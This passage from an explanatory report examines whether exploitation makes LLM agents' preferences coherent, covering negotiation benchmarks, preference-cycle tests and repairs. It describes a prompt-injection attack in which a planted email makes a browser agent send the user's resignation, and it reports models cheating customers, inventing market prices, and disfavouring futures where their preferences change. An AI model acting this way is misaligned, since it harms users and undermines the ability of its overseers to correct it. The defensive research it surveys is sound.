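These correlations probably overstate the effect. The researchers varied what the item was worth to each side, and expressed the opening and final prices as positions between those two values. Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and the final price is always 48, with a buyer who values the item at 70. If the item is worth 20 to the seller, the two prices are 60% and 56% of the way up the range. If it is worth 40, they are 33% and 27% of the way up. Both percentages fall although neither price changed, so they would be correlated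 even if the opening price had no effect on the final price. The models often opened at 50 or another round number, so this could account for a good part of the correlations.

### Experts who cheat their customers

A mechanic usually knows more than a car's owner about what is wrong with the car, and can charge for work it didn't need or didn't get. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for the four experts and four customers in a market like this.

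Each customer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. The big repair costs the expert $6 and fixes either problem. The small repair costs $2 and fixes only small problems. A fixed problem is worth $10 to the customer, who can also stay away and collect $1.60. In the version without rules against cheating, an expert makes the most from each visit by doing the small repair and charging for the big one. A customer who expects this should also expect to gain

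0.5 × $10 − price

from a visit. At a price of $3 that is $2, which beats staying away. At $4 it is only $1, so the customer should stay at home.

In one-off markets of this kind, customers almost always stayed away unless the experts were told to maximize everyone's combined earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and customers began to visit, but they looked mainly at the price and not at what the experts stood to gain by cheating. Experts told to maximize their own earnings gave the small repair to nearly every customer with a big problem.

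In one version, the customers could recognize these experts from earlier rounds and avoid the cheats, but they kept going back. Together, the four customers earned an average of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the roughly $102 they would have earned by not visiting any expert. They earned more when they couldn't recognize the experts. When the experts had no stated objective, though, customers earned more if they could recognize them, so recognition had no consistent effect.

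People don't do especially well in this market either. In an earlier experiment with human players, where customers had no way to recognize experts, the experts undertreated 73% of customers with big problems. Customers earned an average of $1.21 a round, also less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. GPT-5.1 experts without a stated objective undertreated nearly all customers with big problems, while those instructed to care only about fairness undertreated 1.7% of them.

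The experts profited from knowing something the customers didn't, so the customers' losses aren't money pumps. A customer with consistent preferences and the same naive expectations would have lost just as much. The experts had no need to become more coherent, because cheating served the goal in their instructions very well.

### Defensive instructions and newer models

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that buy products or schedule meetings for a user. It is probably the follow-up that Huang and colleagues promised on whether agents can resist strange tactics, since it comes from the same laboratory and includes whimsical opponents. An agent's score is the share of the available gain it wins for the user. In the earlier sale of a desk, with reservation prices of £60 and £100, a buyer's agent that paid £98 would score 0.05, because it won £2 of the £40 available.

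GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored close to zero as buyers, even against ordinary sellers. Instructions to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in buying and 0.21 in scheduling, but hardly helped GPT-4.1. When scheduling meetings with manipulative opponents, all the models except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused a deal, and the times they agreed to were much worse for their users. They refused more often when buying. Purchases at or above the buyer's limit score zero, so the buying scores don't measure how often an agent accepted a deal worse than no deal.

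*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) criticizes this type of test because the result depends on which model plays the other side. The criticism seems fair. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the buying test, and GPT-4.1 captured 80% of the available gain in their version. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference between almost nothing and 80% can't be due to GPT-4.1 alone.

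In the adapted test, GPT-5.5 captured 98.5% of the gain and GPT-5.2 captured 72.7%. GPT-5.5 was also clearly better at haggling over second-hand goods, but hardly better at negotiating job contracts. When Hua and colleagues trained a small model on the buying test, its score on that test rose from 0.17 to 0.84, but its average on five other negotiation tasks barely changed.

Selling can be a separate weakness. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.1 negotiated as a seller with several buyers, it closed 68% of its deals but captured only about 18% of the available gain. None of these experiments included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5's results are a reason to expect both models to haggle better over prices.

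### Errors that consistent preferences would prevent

The more capable models were usually better at keeping to budgets and ignoring planted instructions, but capability gave less protection against first offers or against an opponent that had practised on the model. Consistent preferences wouldn't have fixed most of these problems.

However, a seller that applied its assigned values consistently would not sell a $4 bean for $3, even if it believed that the buyer couldn't pay more, because the bean would still be worth $4 to the seller. Selling would be right if the seller believed the beans would soon be worthless. Similarly, a player that understood the rules and applied its values consistently would not accept 5 points after agreeing to a cost of 30.

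These losses may still not come from inconsistent preferences. The model may have lost track of the numbers or, like the office shopkeeper, may put being agreeable ahead of making money. But if the story temporarily changes what a bean is worth to the model, a trader could tell the story, buy a bean for $3, and sell it back for $4 once the effect has passed. The coffee-bean seller couldn't buy beans back, so the experiment couldn't detect this. Researchers have used other tests to look for preference cycles in language models.

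A narrow patch, such as a few lines of ordinary software that block sales below $4, would stop the loss. The owner would set the limit and could change it at any time, so the patch would give the agent no new reason to resist correction.

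## Whether language models' preferences can be money-pumped

Researchers ask a language model to make thousands of choices between two options, looking for circular preferences that a trader could exploit. The tests involve no actual trades, so they can reveal inconsistent preferences but don't establish that anyone could make money from them.

### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on a list of 500 possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question described two events, and the model had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which it would prefer.

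Some models' answers depend on which option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each event an average utility μ and a variance σ² to allow for answers that change from one occasion to the next. It predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

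where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a bicycle has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all of a model's choices, the more consistent those choices are.

The predictions improved as models got larger, and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, less than 1% of randomly chosen triples of events formed a cycle, whereas answering at random would produce cycles in 25% of them. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, which is the value expected utility theory requires.

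However, an exploiter would look for triples that form cycles rather than choose triples at random. A list of 500 events contains about 20.7 million triples, so if even one in a thousand formed a cycle, the exploiter would have more than 20,000 cycles to choose from.

Combining the two orders can also hide a weakness. A model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between everything. That may describe its values fairly, but a trader chooses which option to list first, and could get this model to accept any swap by listing it first. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which inferred what models would pay for various features, found that the larger models were mostly consistent but smaller ones often had a strong order bias.

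### Telling a cycle from noise

Suppose two purchasing agents each choose between office chairs of brands A, B and C. One slightly prefers A to B and B to C, but its answers vary a lot. The other consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

| | Noisy agent | Cyclic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 55% | 90% |
| Chooses B over C | 55% | 90% |
| Chooses A over C | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that one answer per pair forms a cycle | 24% | 73% |
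| Result when the majority of many answers decides | A, then B, then C | Still a cycle |

If you ask the noisy agent each question only once, its answers will form a cycle about a quarter of the time. A trader might collect some fees from this agent by luck, but its owner could prevent that by having it answer each question many times and follow the majority. Taking the majority would only make the cyclic agent's cycle more reliable, and a trader who knows the cycle can lead the agent through the same loop of trades as the coffee drinker.

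In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tried to separate noise from structure in the choices of seven open models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in both orders and under four wordings.

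If a model has a single ranking and its answers vary only through independent noise, its choices should satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if it chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models violated this condition more than noise could explain, even with the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

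That example is a real cycle, but many violations may not be. An agent that chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, fails the test, yet its majority choices still rank A first and C last. Intransitive answers can also come from patchy knowledge rather than preferences, as in the factual tasks, such as picking the larger of two cities.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several rankings that are each consistent but can combine into a cycle, as the votes of Bales's company board did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to explain Gemma 4 31B's answers, while DeepSeek-R1 14B's required nearly five. A trader would have to spread the swaps over several conversations if a model kept to one ranking throughout each conversation, but might need only one conversation if the model drew a new ranking for each offer.

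### Better versions of the same option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the claim that consistency comes with scale. They took events from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. Suppose a model prefers saving a wetland to opening a library, and prefers saving the wetland and a rare bird to saving the wetland alone. If it then chooses the library over saving both the wetland and the bird, its preferences form a cycle.

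The researchers had each model choose between the versions of 100 events and 30 other statements, 20 times per pairing, for a total of 420,000 choices per model. For each event and statement, they checked whether the model's rate of choosing the event ever fell as the event got better. On average across 16 model configurations, the rate never fell in 59.5% of cases. When models compared two versions of the same event directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they mostly understood which was better.

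Model size made no clear difference to the scores. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's Nano, Mini and full-sized versions scored 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3%. With reasoning on, they scored 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but the full-sized model still did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60%. Reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is very strict, because a model fails if its rate drops from 50% to 45%, a difference of one answer in 20. Such a drop is a cycle only if the model usually chooses the worse version over the library and usually chooses the library over the better version. The rates mostly rose as they should, so the share of cases containing a usable cycle is probably well below 40%.

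### The same choice during a different task

The task surrounding a question can also change a model's answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make a total of over 1.2 million choices, either in reply to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Part of the study repeated the *Utility Engineering* method with 50 outcomes.

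The overall rankings were very similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The researchers also used the fitted utilities to calculate how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and Llama 3.1 8B the least, which fits poorly with the idea that more capable models have more settled preferences.

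An agent whose exchange rates vary this much might buy at a high price during one task and sell at a low price during another, as with the train ticket under two descriptions. But a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what it expects a Reddit user to choose. In that case the different answers wouldn't conflict, and a trader couldn't learn from them what the model itself would pay.

The stable overall ranking may also help explain why *Utility Engineering* found a low rate of cycles. A long and varied list contains many easy comparisons. For example, almost any ranking puts curing Alzheimer's disease above receiving a dollar.

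### Budgets and gambles

Economists can test whether an agent's choices are consistent by giving it a budget and watching what it buys as prices change. Suppose tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2 on Monday, and the prices are swapped on Tuesday. An agent with £10 a day buys two packets of tea and four of coffee on Monday, then four of tea and two of coffee on Tuesday. On each day, it could have bought the other day's basket for £8. Its choices therefore imply that it prefers each basket to the other, and no utility function that always values having more can fit both choices.

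*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes two ways to score such choices. The Critical Cost Efficiency Index is 1 for consistent choices and 0.8 here, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. A money pump index measures how much money a trader could in principle extract, which here is £4 of the £20 spent. Researchers can calculate it without making any trades.

Early GPT models did well on these tests. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) put 25 budget decisions to GPT-3.5 in each of four areas, including risk and food. According to Andrews, its average efficiency was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's in similar experiments. He notes that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so a harder one could find more inconsistency. Later research he cites found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert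 made its choices considerably less consistent.

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a preregistered study of another inconsistency, which is easier to exploit through trade. Suppose an agent prices a risky gamble at £6 and a safe one at £5, but chooses the safe one when offered both. A trader who owns both gambles could sell the agent the risky one for £6, take it back in exchange for the safe one, and then buy the safe one back for £5. The trader would again own both gambles and have gained £1. Higher reasoning settings made this inconsistency less common, though how much varied between developers.

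### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have run a full money pump against a language-model agent and taken value from it. Andrews credits Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) with observing that money pumps can exploit models' intransitive rankings, but mentions no completed trades. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) set up problems with several resources, counted the cycles in a model's choices between them, and asked the model whether it wanted to remove each cycle, but did not run any trades.

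Tests of models' probabilities, such as the one by Andrews and Sarkar, also calculate whether a model could be exploited but don't place the bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) records only whether a Dutch book exists, because a bettor could make any guaranteed profit larger by raising the stakes.

A real test could give an agent a voucher for a brand A chair and a budget to protect. The vouchers would have to stay the same throughout, and the agent would have to care only about its final voucher and remaining money. Otherwise, as *A confusion about preference orderings* points out, it might like cycling through the vouchers.

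The researchers would next have to find out how much the agent would pay for each swap, because a forced choice shows only which option it takes. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* explains that the usual pump works only if the agent still prefers A to B after paying the fee, and a preference can be too weak for that.

The money should also matter to the agent's task. In *Utility Engineering*, even the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility in only a little over 60% of open-ended questions. *Do LLMs have desires* reports that promising models an outcome they had ranked highly did not improve their performance above the baseline. A model's choice between imaginary chairs may therefore be a poor predictor of how it would spend a company's budget.

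Finally, the agent would need a record of every trade, because otherwise it might repeat a purchase only because it forgot the first one, as happened with the Stockholm café's supplies. It would also need a full list of the coming offers, since a loss counts as a money pump only if the agent knew what it would be offered. Many reasoning models would probably foresee the loop and refuse the last swap, so the researchers should also try a forcing pump, which works on agents with foresight.

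It would also help to offer the trades in reverse. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should pay to trade A for C, C for B and B for A, but refuse to pay for the reverse trades. If it pays in both directions, it is probably just agreeable, like the office shopkeeper.

### Consistency without exploitation

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models had more consistent preferences, but nobody had money-pumped the models, so exploitation is a poor explanation for the difference. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' values were more similar to each other, and suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text.

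Training in reasoning is another likely cause. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that the order of options and their framing as gains or losses affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. Their comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that training in mathematics was a key factor. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models complied better with the four expected utility axioms when they deliberated.

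The evidence on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is mixed. In the wetland-style test, GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% before post-training and 79.5% after. But when *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) gave ten Llama models choices between gambles, only the chat and instruction-tuned versions violated transitivity, and Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for 7 of the 11 violations. Differences between the tests may explain part of this disagreement. A model whose answers are all close to 50% will often fail a test that penalizes every small drop, but such a failure is little evidence of a cycle.

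All of these influences count as coherence pressure if they make choices more consistent, but none requires a trader or a loss. Andrews proposes a more direct form of pressure, in which developers penalize inconsistent choices during training. To attribute greater consistency to exploitation, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, let traders exploit only one, and find that it became more consistent than the other in choices unrelated to its losses.

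Greater consistency, whatever its cause, could affect deference. *Utility Engineering* asked models about futures in which their preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank futures lower when those futures reversed a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes.

These answers also depend on the task. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three tasks. A principal who asked only the plain question would therefore have missed the conflict.

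## How exploitation losses are repaired

A developer whose agent keeps losing money can change the software around the agent, the agent's instructions, or the model itself. The argument that exploitation makes agents coherent works only if the repair also affects preferences unrelated to the loss. The cheapest repairs don't do this, and there is little evidence that the expensive ones do.

### A limit in the software

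Suppose an online shop's agent makes a million sales a year, and one in 200 is below cost, at an average loss of $5. The shop then loses 5,000 × $5 = $25,000 a year on these sales.

The shop can add a check to its payment software that rejects any sale below cost. If a programmer can write this for $2,000, it pays for itself in about a month. The check works even against tricks nobody has invented yet, because it depends only on the price and the cost. It doesn't change the agent's preferences, so a customer with a good story can still talk the agent into agreeing to sell an item that cost the shop $4 for $3, but the sale won't go through.

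A price floor set at cost still allows bad bargains at or above it. If the same 5,000 customers now buy at cost, and a firmer seller would have made $4 on each item, the shop still misses out on $20,000. The software also needs a record of what each item cost, which Claudius often didn't have. A strict floor also blocks some sensible sales, such as clearing milk that expires tomorrow, so somebody must be able to lift it.

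Researchers also use floors like this in training. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a buyer by having it haggle with another model. Their software intercepted any move by the seller that broke its cost limit, so that the buyer would learn to bargain rather than exploit the seller's mistakes.

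### Procedures and prompts

A required procedure changes what the agent knows when it chooses. Claudius's prices improved once it had to research a product before quoting a price. But the procedure delays every request and helps only with the mistakes it was designed for. Looking up wholesale prices wouldn't have exposed the forged board documents. A procedure can also make an agent's behaviour look more consistent even if its preferences haven't changed, since an agent that consults the same price list every time will quote the same price however the customer words the question.

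A new prompt can change an agent's choices for as long as the prompt is in place. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues gave each target model the transcripts of its worst losses and had it write a short list of notes on its mistakes. They added the notes to the model's instructions and reran the games against the same attackers. In the game of dividing 100 points, all six models then had a net gain. GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 points a game to gaining 7, and GPT-5.2 from losing 13.1 to gaining 9.3.

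This is a good result for a few lines of text. But an even split would have earned each model 20 points, and none reached 10, so they must have either accepted poor splits or failed to agree in many games. The attackers in this test also couldn't adapt to the notes. Wang and colleagues report that preliminary tests with newly optimized attackers went well in most settings, though a minority needed further rounds of repair. These preliminary tests matter more than the main one, because KataGo's repaired versions also did well against old attacks. A note about dividing points gives an agent no reason to make its other preferences, such as its ranking of office chairs, more coherent.

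### Training on attacks

Training changes the model itself, so the repair doesn't depend on a particular prompt. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this training for an agent that operates a web browser. A second language model acts as the attacker. It writes a malicious email or web page and sends it to a simulator, which returns the browser agent's likely actions and reasoning. The attacker revises its text and tries again. It learns from its successes and failures through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

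One attack placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks from its automated attacker and released it to all Atlas users.

This training takes far more resources than a prompt, and it can teach a model to refuse legitimate requests along with malicious ones. New attacks remain possible. OpenAI compares planted instructions to scams against people and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. The training makes the agent give more weight to where an instruction came from, but it doesn't remove conflicts among the agent's other preferences.

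### Rewarding good trades

After Claudius's first month, Anthropic suggested stronger prompts and structured reflection on the shop's results as near-term repairs. For the longer term, it proposed reinforcement learning that would reward sound business decisions and discourage selling heavy metals at a loss. Reinforcement learning is the broadest of these repairs because the developer doesn't have to diagnose each mistake. It is also the closest to the mechanism in the coherence argument, since the losses would change the agent.

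Liu and colleagues tested something close to Anthropic's proposal. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was its share of the available gain. Walking away earned 0. If the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, any deal earned a negative reward, and an offer over budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

The model trained on 802 products. It soon learned to open with very low offers, but sellers walked away. It then became more moderate, and eventually learned to open low and talk the seller down. On new products, it went over budget in 0.10% of negotiations, down from 10.35% before training. When it made a deal, its share of the available gain rose from 24% to 84%. In one case with a $56 budget, the untrained model opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its next turn, while the trained one opened at $10 and paid $30.

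The budget result is a weak argument for training, because a software limit would have stopped every one of those offers. The bargaining result is a much better argument, because no simple rule could have produced it.

Rewards can also teach behavior the developer didn't want. Hua and colleagues trained a small model to haggle over second-hand goods, and it learned to cite market prices it had made up. An AI shopkeeper rewarded only for profit might similarly learn to refuse refunds that customers deserve. Claude Opus 5 mostly refused such refunds in simulation.

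| Repair | What changes | Main cost | Losses that remain | More coherent elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in software | What the agent is able to do | Some programming, and a few good sales blocked | Bad deals within the limit | No |
| Required procedure | What the agent knows when it chooses | Time on every request | Tricks the procedure doesn't check for | No |
| Changed prompt | Choices while the prompt is in place | A few lines of text | New attacks and weak bargaining | Little reason to expect it |
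| Training on attacks | How the model responds to similar attacks | Computing, and possibly too many refusals | Attacks unlike those in training | Little reason to expect it |
| Rewards for trading results | How the model trades | Computing, and side effects such as bluffing | Losses in other kinds of trade | Possible, but apparently untested |

### Two repairs for a cycle

General repair is most likely when an agent has circular preferences. Suppose a purchasing agent prefers chair A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $10 for each swap to a chair it prefers. If it starts with A, a dealer can trade it C, then B, then A again, and make $30 each time around.

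The company could forbid the agent from returning to a brand it has already held. The agent would then pay $10 to swap A for C and another $10 to swap C for B, and the software would block the swap back to A. This caps the loss at $20, but the agent ends up with B, which it likes less than the chair it started with. An agent that knew the rule and could look ahead would see that C leads to B and would keep A.

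Foresight doesn't help against a forcing pump like the coffee waiter's. The agent pays the dealer at the start to keep chair A. Because it never gives the chair up, the rule against returning to an earlier brand never applies.

The rule also prevents the company from going back to brand A if B turns out to be flimsy or A's price halves. But a single rule can cover every product the agent buys, including those for which nobody has found a cycle.

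Suppose the developer instead trains the agent to prefer A to C, so its ranking becomes A, B, C. It then refuses every swap in the loop, and it has no reason to pay the dealer at the start, because it can keep A for free by refusing the offers. It can still switch brands when prices change.

But the developer could have broken the cycle in other places. Training the agent to prefer B to A would give the ranking B, C, A, and training it to prefer C to B would give C, A, B. Any of these rankings stops the loss, but the developer can't tell from the loss which is best for the company and has to find that out separately.

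A cycle over three couriers would also remain unless the training happened to generalize. With 12 couriers there are 220 sets of three, so fixing them one at a time isn't practical. It would be better for the developer to reward consistent choices across a wide range of products, but someone whose only complaint is a $30 loss on chairs is unlikely to do that.

### One general repair or many narrow ones

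General repair is most attractive when many losses share a cause. The office shop's discounts, gifts and refunds probably all came from eagerness to please, but a developer using narrow patches would need a separate rule, with exceptions, for each. Suppose each patch costs $2,000 to write and $500 a year to maintain, and retraining costs $100,000. After one year, forty patches would have cost as much as retraining. The cost of patching would probably grow faster than the number of patches, because each new rule can conflict with the old ones. Retraining might also stop tricks that no customer has tried yet.

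For the shop that loses $25,000 a year, though, a $2,000 check is clearly a better buy than retraining. A retrained model also needs retesting, since training can make other behaviour worse.

Losses also often have different causes. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* put 17 models under several kinds of pressure while they bargained for users. Planted instructions increased the rate of breaches by 16 percentage points, while urgency added one point and appeals to authority none. Lowball offers and stonewalling, which involve no planted instructions, reduced the agents' success rate by 7 and 9 points, so an agent that had learned to ignore planted instructions could still give in to a stubborn buyer.

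A repair can also cover many attacks without changing the agent. *WARD* (2026) trained a separate model to guard web agents against planted instructions. The guard still detected nearly all of them when attackers targeted the guard itself. It also performed well against adaptive attacks on question answering, summarization and coding, which were very different from its training. So a developer who prefers general protection to many separate patches may still leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

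### How far the training carries over

Negotiation training seems to carry over well to new opponents in the same kind of negotiation. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4, a much stronger seller than the one it had trained with. The trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, but the untrained model's fell from 0.01 to −0.27, so the benefit of training shrank only from 0.75 to 0.68. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly every offer, the benefit was still 0.49, although the trained buyer's reward was only 0.12. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* also reports that a seller trained on its profits could handle buyers with unfamiliar styles and budgets.

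The training carries over less reliably to other kinds of negotiation. Hua and colleagues trained each copy of a small model on one of six tasks, then tested every copy on all six. Haggling over second-hand goods and buying in a marketplace both involve a single price, and training on either helped with the other. Training on haggling raised the marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49. But training on scheduling meetings lowered the haggling score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-contract score from 0.48 to 0.31. Marketplace training left the average score steady, but the haggling score rose by 0.18 and the job-contract score fell by 0.11.

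Hua and colleagues got one model to do about as well as GPT-5.1 across the six tasks, with an average of 0.63, by training it on each task in turn, in an order chosen to limit the damage. A deliberately bad order gave an average of 0.56. If training on one task had taught the model a generally sensible way of pursuing its user's interests, the order shouldn't have needed such careful choosing.

More abstract training may transfer more widely. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, trained a small model on economics problems and then had it play unfamiliar games against itself. It reached a Nash equilibrium in 69% of games, up from 59%, though in one game the rate fell from 65% to 50%. Its win rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 49% to 56%, but this could easily be chance, since it played each of the ten games only ten times. Equilibrium play also isn't always profitable.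 In the prisoner's dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

The best evidence for general repair comes from training models to resist planted instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to rank conflicting instructions by their source, with the system first, then the developer, the user and tool output. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks, which included attacks unlike those in training and attacks by human testers. Many attacks rely on an agent taking orders from the wrong source, so one repair could plausibly weaken them all.

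*AdvSim2Real* (2026) warns that attackers who adapt get past defences trained on a fixed set of attacks, so its method changes the tasks and the attacks as the agent learns. Against a strong attacker it had not encountered in training, the trained agent completed 33.6% more web tasks than the original model. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained agents on their own failures, which substantially reduced the success of new attackers trained against each agent.

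*RAISED* (2026) is more cautious about its defence. It reports testing the defence against an automated attacker, which never got enough feedback to improve. The paper does not count the attacker's failure as a success for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Protection against one type of attack may not extend to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that rank documents or grade answers. Training against small wording changes often did little against planted text, and sometimes made models more vulnerable to it. Training against planted text usually helped less against wording changes, although it transferred better in reward models, which grade other models' answers. None of these models were agents, so this is weaker evidence than the tests on browsing agents.

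All these tests count good deals or successful attacks. An agent could do well on every one and still have circular preferences, such as preferring chair A to chair B, B to C, and C to A.

### Becoming capable and becoming coherent

Training for better results might make an agent more capable without making it much more coherent. People who want to achieve more tend to earn money, take courses and get to know influential people, whereas those sorting out conflicting desires might go on a long walk or take a holiday to think about what they want. These activities compete for time, and some people spend years sorting out their desires without achieving much else. A developer with a limited budget faces a similar choice. Teaching an AI shopkeeper about suppliers and fraud will usually increase profits more than searching its preferences for cycles.

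The comparison with people is loose, and long tasks require some coherence. A shopkeeper that abolishes discounts on Monday and restores them on Thursday can't carry out a pricing plan, so rewarding a month's profit should favour agents that stick to their plans. But the task only requires the shop as a whole to behave consistently. Written notes, price floors and procedures can provide much of that consistency even if the model still has conflicting preferences about matters that never come up in the shop.

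### Retraining after real losses

There seems to be no public case of a developer retraining a deployed agent because it lost money in trades. The closest case is Atlas, which OpenAI retrained after attacks on it succeeded, when people were already using it. But OpenAI's own automated attacker found those attacks, and they involved planted instructions rather than bad trades. Claudius lost real money, and it got newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. KataGo's developer retrained it after real defeats, but it had lost games rather than money.

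Companies may have retrained trading agents without announcing it, since few would want to advertise that their agent had been selling goods below cost.

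## Security against adversaries with limited resources

A money pump proves that an agent could lose money, even if nobody can find the pump or would bother to use it. Real exploiters are bounded adversaries, with limited computing power, information and money. An agent can be safe from all of them and still violate the axioms of expected utility. The amount of coherence that exploitation can produce therefore depends on how capable the exploiters are.

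### When exploitation pays

An exploiter has to find a weakness, pay for the search, and make a profit before the agent changes. Let S be the cost of the search and q the chance that it succeeds. Let N be the number of times the exploiter can use the weakness before somebody fixes it, g the takings each time, and c the cost of the trades each time. Exploitation is worth attempting only if the expected takings exceed the expected costs:

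q × N × g > S + q × N × c

The purchasing agent prefers chair A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a dealer $30 each time round the loop. The dealer doesn't know about the cycle, and thinks $2,000 of test offers would have a 25% chance of revealing one. Delivering and collecting the chairs costs $12 a loop, and the company's accountant will notice after 20 loops. The dealer can therefore expect to take 0.25 × 20 × $30 = $150 and spend $2,000 + 0.25 × 20 × $12 = $2,060, so a sensible dealer won't try. Even a dealer who was sure of finding the cycle would spend $2,240 to take $600, so the agent is safe even though it is as incoherent as the coffee drinker.

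This condition covers only adversaries who want money. The journalists who emptied the office shop wanted a story, and the researchers who beat KataGo wanted to know whether they could. Tseng and colleagues' standard for Go programs is similar but measured in computing instead of money.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The best-developed theory of a less demanding standard concerns beliefs. The classic Dutch book argument requires an agent to be safe from every possible set of bets, which means knowing every logical fact. For example, suppose an agent will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Anyone who has calculated the digit can take the agent's money with certainty. If the digit is a 7, the laws of probability require the agent to be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

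In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) replaced this requirement with one that a computer can meet. Their criterion describes a market in mathematical claims:

1. Each day, the reasoner gives every sentence in a formal language a price between $0 and $1, which is its probability for that sentence. It must buy and sell shares at that price, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
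2. A slow process of deduction publishes a growing list of theorems.
3. A trader is a program that sees the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It must work out its strategy in polynomial time, which means that its running time on day n can grow like n² or n¹⁰, but can't keep doubling every day.
4. Each day, an accountant values the trader's holdings in every possible world that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The trader exploits the reasoner if these valuations never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit.

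A reasoner satisfies the criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on the trader gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the reasoner.

The traders' orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Otherwise the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no workable price. At any price below 50 cents it would be true and everyone would buy, and at 50 cents or more it would be false and everyone would sell.

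Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program and prove that it satisfies the criterion. Each day the program takes a growing list of traders, limits each one's budget, and combines them into a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

The criterion rules out any permanent mistake that an efficient trader could profit from. The trader doesn't need to know which sentences are true. If the prices of a sentence and its negation always added up to 90 cents, for example, a trader could buy both every day and gain 10 cents each time. The reasoner's prices must therefore converge, and their limits satisfy all the laws of probability.

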